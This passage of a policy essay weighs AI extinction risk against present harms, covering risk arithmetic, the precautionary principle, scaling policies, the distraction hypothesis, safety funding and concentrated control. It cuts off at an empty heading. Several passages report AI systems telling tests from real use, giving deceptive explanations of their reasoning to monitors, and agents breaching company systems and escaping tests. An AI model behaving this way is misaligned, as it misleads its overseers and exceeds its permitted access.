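Physicists have faced the opposite problem, a calculated risk so small that it seemed safe to ignore. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island began operating in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below about two in a billion a year.

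Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

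Such mistakes are not rare. The strange matter analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting for this revealed no new danger, and Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

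The safety arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, changed over time. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a study of how a court might handle a lawsuit against the collider, lists these arguments. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider might. Physicists then argued that any black hole would evaporate, until a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned whether it would. One physicist nevertheless put the risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ in spoken remarks, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of the physics on which such a number depends.

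Ord and colleagues think a safety case is better when it has several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. The collider's later safety analysis did this by arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any left over would keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, natural collisions would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

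The formula has less effect on estimates of AI risk because they are much higher. A small chance of error might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%. The adjustment can still matter near a break-even point. Suppose someone estimates a 0.01% risk of AI catastrophe but accepts a 10% chance that their reasoning is unsound, in which case they think the risk would be 2%. Their full estimate is about 0.21%, which is enough to justify the precaution in the earlier example. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, since someone who puts the risk at 95% should also allow for being wrong.

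One objection is that this reasoning would give us grounds to worry about even trivial actions, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. That answer doesn't remove the concern about AI, because people have described how an AI system could take power, even if critics such as Thorstad find the description unconvincing.

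Johnson doubts that cost-benefit analysis can help a court with such cases. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had calculated that the Long Island collider would have a net loss of $100 million, valuing human extinction at $600 trillion and assuming a 1-in-10-million chance of it each year. Johnson assumed somewhat larger scientific benefits and a somewhat lower value for a life, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. A more usual value for a life would have produced a very large loss.

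Johnson suggests that judges should instead examine how likely the experts are to be wrong. They can ask how new the theory is, how many steps the argument has, whether colleagues feel free to disagree, and who would lose money or status if the project stopped. An AI company that assesses its own models has a conflict of interest of this last kind, which is a reason to value outside reviews like METR's. People whose careers depend on warning about AI have a conflict of interest too.

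### Precautions carry risks too

The precautionary principle is an older approach to weak evidence. A moderate version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Under stronger versions, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including precaution. Requiring more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait. Slowing AI could likewise harm patients by delaying medical discoveries. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Having a sick child or having just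 read about rogue AI may affect which of these dangers a person notices.

This is a strong objection to demanding proof of safety, but it doesn't affect the moderate version, which already requires measures to be worth their cost. Sunstein also accepts that irreversible and catastrophic harms can justify extra caution. Being able to undo a mistake limits the harm it can do. Suppose a company could release an AI system now or spend a year testing it, and the delay would cost the public $3 trillion. If the system has a 1% chance of a fault that the company could fix for $100 billion, the expected cost of releasing it now is $1 billion, and the company should go ahead. If it has a 1% chance of a fault that kills every American, the expected cost is $34 trillion, and the company should wait, provided the test can find the fault.

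Irreversibility alone is too broad a standard. A patient who dies waiting for a drug cannot be brought back, and Randal Quran Reid will never get back his week in jail. Harm is of special concern when it also destroys people's ability to correct later mistakes. Extinction would destroy that ability completely, and a permanent dictatorship would come close.

### How much proof a law needs

Lawmakers face a version of the same problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The evidence is also uneven. It is robust for harm from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks that depend on future abilities it comes from models, laboratory studies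 and theory.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks, and said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. He then asked three academic leaders for advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes more than harm already observed. We can know what a nuclear weapon would do, for example, without watching one explode. Historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave can all count as evidence.

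The nuclear example shows that prediction can be excellent evidence when it rests on a well-tested theory, as physicists' predictions about nuclear reactions did. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a superintelligent system would have. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the science of AI is immature, and place loss of control among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing. They put large-scale job losses, which people often count as a present harm, in the same group. They list scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence.

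Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a demand for proof can become an excuse for delay. A doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and a scientist argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence overrepresents some risks and underrepresents others, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A record of success can also mislead, as it did with *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

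Companies may even have a reason not to collect evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help the other side in court. If the law doesn't require companies to record dangers, a company that records them anyway may face more legal trouble than one that doesn't.

Companies don't necessarily dominate the evidence that reaches officials, though. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on US federal AI policy and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than companies did. This finding doesn't show whose comments had more influence.

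The comparison with tobacco is also selective, because some early warnings turn out to be wrong. In 1977, after saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats, American regulators proposed banning it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later found that the sweetener caused tumors in rats through a process that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The mistake did little harm because Congress had required only a label.

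The best idea in Casper and colleagues' paper is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone rules that make companies register their most powerful models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also favor incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protection.

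Process rules have drawbacks, including paperwork that large companies can handle more easily than small ones. Critics also fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the information could do this only by persuading people, which is a proper use of evidence. But because process rules don't themselves stop anything, a government could collect excellent reports and still be too late if a dangerous system is months away.

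### Rules that wait for a test result

A lawmaker who doesn't want to act too early or too late can decide in advance what evidence will trigger which response. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to help a novice make a biological weapon might still agree on what a company should do if its model can.

AI companies adopted this idea before governments did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy and promised to pause development if a model was about to become dangerously capable before adequate protections were ready. Eleven other companies followed, and their policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR examined 12 policies in 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting a model's release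 and eight for halting development.

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the preset levels it used to judge its models had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish whether the models had exceeded the preset level. Anthropic added protections anyway, which was a reasonable response to an unclear result. It would be much harder to justify halting a whole company's research on the same evidence.

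Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in binding the company while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on risk reports and outside reviews of them. But a company's safety rule gives weak protection if the company can rewrite it when it hurts its business, however good the tests are.

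Companies' rules also measure different things. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross one and not the other. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at all. Anterola and colleagues propose a common scale that starts from expected harm for each type of attack:

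E = N × P × h

The expected annual loss from an attack is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $100 million. If an AI model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to $300 million, an increase of $200 million. Regulators could set a limit on that increase and adjust it for how widely the company releases the model.

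Triggers based on estimated harm are most precise for familiar harms, where there are already many cases to count. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, though most of their other inputs are their own judgments. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to set a number. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, they look for a break in the usual rate of progress instead of estimating harm.

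Legal safeguards triggered by test results may also fail to activate when they are needed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. A law that relies on test results should therefore specify what happens when the results are unclear, and it could also count incidents outside the laboratory as triggers.

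Similar rules already exist for some present harms. Under US guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. Somebody has to collect the selection figures before regulators can apply this test. If the screening program accepted 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio would be 70%, and the employer might have to justify using the program.

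### The same standard for present harm

Both sides of the priorities dispute face the complaint that there isn't enough evidence. Opponents of SB 1047 said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also quote a policy adviser who said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Someone who accepts that argument about extinction but rejects it about discrimination, or the reverse, needs to explain the difference.

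People have documented cases of discrimination by AI, but no case of AI causing extinction. Even so, the size of a documented harm can be unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-generated scams and sexual images are well documented, although systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what older technology already allowed. Companies often raise this question about biological weapons, since a criminal could also use a search engine. It applies equally to present harm. Human recruiters turn away good candidates without giving reasons, and witnesses pick out innocent people. To know how much harm a screening program adds, an auditor would have to compare it with the recruiters it replaced.

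The standard of evidence also depends on the claim. A record of wrongful arrests is good evidence that police need better rules for facial recognition, but weak evidence that democracy will collapse.

The weight given to weak evidence should also depend on the proposed measure. A law that is cheap and easy to repeal needs less evidence than one that is expensive and hard to undo, whichever risk it addresses. For example, requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents needs less evidence than stopping them from training new models, and requiring a vendor to explain its AI's scores needs less than breaking the vendor up.

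Even a cheap law may need some evidence about the scale of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a rule giving rejected applicants an explanation would cost employers $50 million a year, and each wrongful rejection costs an applicant $5,000. The rule would have to prevent 10,000 wrongful rejections a year for its benefits to match its cost, and nobody knows whether it would. Loi and colleagues, who argue from rights, would not need that figure, because for them it is enough that a program rejected the bookkeeper and nobody can tell her why.

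## Whether attention and money given to one risk are lost to the other

Choosing between the two risks would matter less if work on one took nothing from the other. Critics of extinction warnings think that talk of AI extinction draws a lot of concern, money or law away from present harms. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, combines several claims that could each be true without the others. People who hear about extinction may worry less about harms such as wrongful arrests. Newspapers and politicians may have less time for those harms, and donors, governments and researchers may have less money and fewer people for them. A voter might worry about both risks while her newspaper covers only one, and a foundation might ignore both the voter and the newspaper when it decides what to fund.

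### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, which was meant to keep the writing style the same across topics.

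The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but expected the two to matter about equally if they happened.

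One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. The third and largest experiment asked the same question and found a rise of 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one.

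Participants read only five headlines, which is a poor approximation of months of news. They also rated each harm separately, so they could give both a ten, whereas an editor with one front page or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

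The autumn of 2026 provided a longer test, though without a control group. Warnings of extinction were widely reported in September. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That figure should have fallen if fear of extinction had displaced concern about everyday harms. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

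Other polls from that month are consistent with this. A Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points, so concern may not have risen, but it didn't collapse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans were still concerned that AI might take jobs. The claim that extinction warnings make the public forget present harms therefore looks wrong, or the effect looks too small to matter much.

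### Coverage and politics

Richards and colleagues expect attention to one risk to distract from the other. They argue that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so everybody may end up focusing on the same issue. A harm can therefore drop out of news coverage and political debate even while people still worry about it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take the argument apart premise by premise. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

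1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate debate about AI policy and call for self-regulation.
3. Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
4. Politicians write laws for future AI.

A further premise is that these effects distract from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

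They find little support for the first. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and probably explains the growth in extinction warnings too. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their own products, and they usually played the risks down. Companies that dwell on the future can still act on present problems. In 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

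Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is always zero-sum, since rules for current AI may lower future risks as well. They accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data first, which someone worried about extinction might expect to achieve nothing.

This is a good answer to the claim that concern about extinction has pushed present harms out of politics, but a weaker one to the claim that it has taken some time away from them. California's legislators might have passed more laws on present harm if they had not spent part of 2024 on SB 1047, and we can't tell from the laws they did pass. The examples are also from 2023 and 2024, before the warnings reached most of the public. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so critics may want to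 check the reasoning.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best recent case for the critics. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and wrote in a post that AI's own developers sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon left before any of his shares in the company vested, so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic sound powerful. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the heads of rival AI companies agreed it was time to slow down, President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

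Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents received orders of magnitude less media attention than Coxon did. They don't find this surprising, because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the idea of extinction is visceral. People in AI safety were also frustrated that the hacks had made so little impression and were eager to amplify the next newsworthy event. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Many say they are concerned about AI when a pollster asks, but few think about it much otherwise.

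The episode shows that a prediction of extinction can attract far more coverage than a real incident, but not that the prediction took coverage away from the incident. The hacks came first, and they got little attention while Coxon was an unknown employee. His resignation may have brought the hacks more attention, since Mint's report on him and the Straits Times report on the September poll both mention AI systems that escaped their tests. The hacks are also an odd example of a neglected present harm, because agents that escape and break into another company are a small loss of control, which makes them some of the best evidence for Coxon's own fears.

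Present harms can receive a smaller share of AI coverage even as the number of stories about them rises. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After the resignation it runs 25, of which 15 are about extinction and ten about present harms. The share devoted to present harms has dropped from 80% to 40%, but readers see two more of those stories than before, and the extra AI stories have taken space from sport or tax policy. To show displacement, researchers would have to count stories about subjects such as facial recognition or hiring software before and after September, and compare the result with the earlier trend. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

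In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he didn't think it held for policy either, because groups campaigning on safety and those campaigning on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts. The October 2026 essay comes close to making the argument again about the press, since it says the media elevate extinction over better-grounded concerns.

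Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, put the complaint more strongly in November. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse but said "1,000 other things" worried him and were already going to happen. If the panic is all about AI killing everyone, he says, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about AI's benefits, such as tutoring and better health care.

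Mollick's prediction did not come true in the first weeks. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged present harms in October, the month after Coxon resigned. Mollick may still be right about subjects that produce no lawsuits or scandals. He thinks journalists pay too little attention to what is happening inside companies and to what workers and managers think. Those stories are slow and undramatic, and they would get little coverage even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

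The claim about attention is therefore only partly right. Extinction gets coverage that better-documented problems don't, but there is little evidence that those problems would get more if extinction got less.

### Money and staff

Money is easier to count than attention, at least for AI safety. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

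Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
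| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| **Total** | **About $0.57 billion** | **About $1.85 billion** |

These numbers are rough. Some money appears twice because funders on the list give to one another. The 2025 figures don't match because Manifund counts Coefficient Giving's grants differently than Coefficient Giving does.

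The best-known fund for AI's social effects is much smaller. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, announced a joint initiative called Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years, about $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. One of the initiative's main concerns is unequal control over AI. MacArthur's president said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes the initiative in similar terms.

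The first grants from the initiative's shared fund came in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and $3 million for a program to help communities influence how AI is used. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, 320 times AI Now's grant, for one new organization, Resolution, to work on alignment.

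Safety appears to get more than 18 times as much as social effects ($1.85 billion against $100 million), but that ratio is misleading. The smaller figure is for a single initiative, Humanity AI, which wasn't the first of its kind that year, according to the Chronicle. The larger figure comes from Manifund's list, which tries to cover a whole field. The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience includes AI's effect on young people, a main subject of the attorneys general's lawsuits. A new German fund on the list supports work on concentrated power. Coefficient Giving is paying $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, whose estimates of who owns the world's AI chips are some of the best evidence for control asymmetry.

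Public spending is even harder to compare, because there is no comparable total across governments for either risk. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but the institute also studies cyberattacks and biological weapons, so only part of its budget goes to loss of control. It runs an alignment research fund of over £27 million, to which companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft contribute. In the United States, a joint program of two government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI.

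Governments also spend money on present harms without labeling it as spending on AI. Taxpayers pay for the lawyers when eight states sue OpenAI, and they pay the ordinary salaries of a labor inspector who investigates a screening program and a judge who hears a case like Randal Quran Reid's. The funding gap between the two fields must therefore be smaller than it appears from philanthropic figures, though nobody knows how much smaller.

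A funding gap between the two risks does not show that one took money from the other. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have never been major funders of work on biased hiring software. If they gave up on AI safety, they would more likely give the money to global health or farm animal welfare, which Coefficient Giving also supports and where it says its giving is growing significantly this year. Funding for work on present harms has also grown during the years of extinction warnings. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for this work in November 2023, and Humanity AI promised more than twice as much two years later.

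A small diversion would be hard to detect, though, and could still do damage. The funders on Manifund's list expected to give about $1.3 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If 5% of that increase would otherwise have gone to work on AI's social effects, that work lost about $64 million, nearly two-thirds of Humanity AI's yearly budget. Funders that support both kinds of work have to choose between them more directly. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has separate programs for AI resilience and civil society, and money it gives to one is not available for the other.

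People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders together have the equivalent of only about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for top talent. A researcher who takes one of those jobs can't spend that time auditing a screening program, so some competition seems likely.

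Many of the people that safety funders most want to recruit were not working on present harms. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders among the staff of leading AI companies, and it gave $10 million toward an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting a mathematician who would otherwise have stayed in number theory does not take anyone away from the campaign against wrongful arrests.

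No published count seems to show what share of AI research goes to each risk, and any count would depend heavily on definitions. Few of the safety papers in Kasirzadeh's review dealt explicitly with extinction, but a method that prevents both dangerous answers and biased ones could be counted under either risk.

Both fields are also tiny compared with the industry they study. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and $1.85 billion is less than 0.2% of that. A government could raise far more money for audits from a small levy on data centers than by redirecting every AI safety grant.

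Of the three claims, the one about attention has the most support, and the one about public concern has the least. The claim about money is plausible for staff and shared budgets, but nobody has shown that money has moved from one field as a whole to the other. Proof of such a shift would not show that it was a mistake. Moving money from audits to effective safety research could be sensible if the chance of extinction this decade is 10%, but would be a waste if the chance is one in a billion. People who disagree about those odds will also disagree about whether to call the shift a distraction.

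## Policies that lower one risk and raise the other

Funding for work on both risks can grow at the same time, but some policies reduce one risk while increasing the other. Keeping powerful AI away from criminals may leave it with a few executives. If it is shared widely instead, it may be impossible to take back.

### Licenses and national projects

A company in a race has a reason to skip safety tests, because a rival may release its model first. Licensing would weaken that reason, since the rival would have to pass the tests too. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of licensing in which a well-funded body of technical experts would test the most advanced models (Guggenheim, *AI & Tech Brief*, 2026). Testing could be voluntary at first, but companies would later have to pass before releasing a model in the United States.

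Licensing also protects companies that already have a license. A large company can afford lawyers and test engineers that a start-up can't, and the licensing body gains power over both.

A single national project would go further by combining the leading companies' work under the government. It would end the race inside the country and give inspectors one organization to watch, although it might speed up the race with other countries. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them does is:

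1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Suppose five AI companies in one country each have an independent 2% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. Merging them into one project that is no more careful would lower that chance to 2%. But the project's leaders would have no domestic competitors, which could make it easier for them to seize power. If an accidental catastrophe and a seizure of power are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a seizure by less than 7.6 percentage points. The limit is lower if the five companies use similar methods and would make the same mistakes, because the merger then prevents less.

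A dispute in early 2026 shows that competition between AI companies offers some protection, but a limited amount. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal to supply its models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics say the terms give the military wide latitude, including to monitor Americans. Competition let the government get around one company's refusal. In a national project, though, there would have been no independent company to refuse, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

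### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Publishing them reduces control asymmetry, because the developer can no longer cut users off, raise the price or see what they ask. Researchers can also study the model without the developer's permission.

Criminals can also download open models and remove their safeguards. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can switch the model off, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. GZERO Media raises this concern about China's open models, which have no "kill switch". Publishing a model could therefore make misuse easier and a loss of control harder to stop.

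A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. That favors waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, though users remain dependent on the company in the meantime.

Companies can also give selected customers access to a model without publishing its weights. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write the code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer a similar model only to a small set of companies. Limiting access can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. But the developer chooses the customers, so a hospital that isn't selected has to rely on its software supplier having access.

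### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the public should ever get the strongest future models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the safety problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The most advanced internal systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. They are also very capable: with help from an unreleased version of Claude, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

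Keeping a model inside the company stops criminals from using it, unless they steal it. It does much less to prevent a loss of control, because a model can escape before the company releases it. Business Today's *Stop training new models* says an Axios report links unreleased models to the July hack of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached the company's own systems during testing and built themselves a message board. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

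An internal model also widens the gap between its owner and everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. A company can use a model like this to build the next one. If capabilities keep advancing at about twice their former pace, as METR found at Anthropic, a company that withheld its best models for a year would leave the public behind by what used to be two years of progress. Schools, hospitals and regulators could not prepare for abilities they had never seen.

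One compromise would limit the strongest models to business, scientific and mathematical uses. That would spread some of the benefits, but the company that built the models would still decide who benefits. A government could instead let companies withhold models but require them to report what the models can do and how employees use them. Nobody else would get the models, but this would stop a company from getting far ahead in secret.

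### Is concentrated control safer?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks concentrated control of AI may be the lesser danger once AI can invent new weapons or rapidly build better AI. He gives his full argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* and debates a writer called cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*

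Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm. In his view, rulers have hurt people mainly because they wanted labor or land, feared for their own lives, or had bad information. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need anyone's labor, would have no rival to fear, and would have an honest adviser. Such a ruler could also make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd therefore expects secure power to improve an ordinary person over time. He puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% to 99%.

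He is more worried about giving this kind of AI to everybody, because defenders would need an answer to every weapon it could invent. With ten kinds of weapon and an independent 95% chance of stopping each, defenders would have only about a 60% chance of stopping all ten. Preventing people from building the weapons would require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would hold concentrated power anyway.

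cousin_it replies that abuse depends mostly on how much more power rulers have than their subjects. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI wouldn't have to mistreat anyone to get resources. But such a ruler would have no use for the people either, and cousin_it notes that the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labor and treated them terribly. Rulers also like advisers who agree with them, so they may demand an AI that does the same. As for weapons, cousin_it expects defenses to improve along with attacks, so that if somebody creates a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can find the cure.

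Both sides rely on guesses, because nobody has ever held secure, absolute power. There is no direct evidence that it makes people better, and Herd says his conclusions are very uncertain. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%, which is as high as many estimates of the chance of extinction. cousin_it's basement cure would have to reach billions of people before the virus did. The case for a benevolent ruler also assumes that the AI reliably obeys, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

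Despite their debate, both writers would prefer that people not build such AI yet, or that they build AI with good values instead of AI that obeys one person. Herd also thinks that publishing the weights of today's models probably makes the world safer, so his argument doesn't support restricting them now.

### Measures that help with both risks

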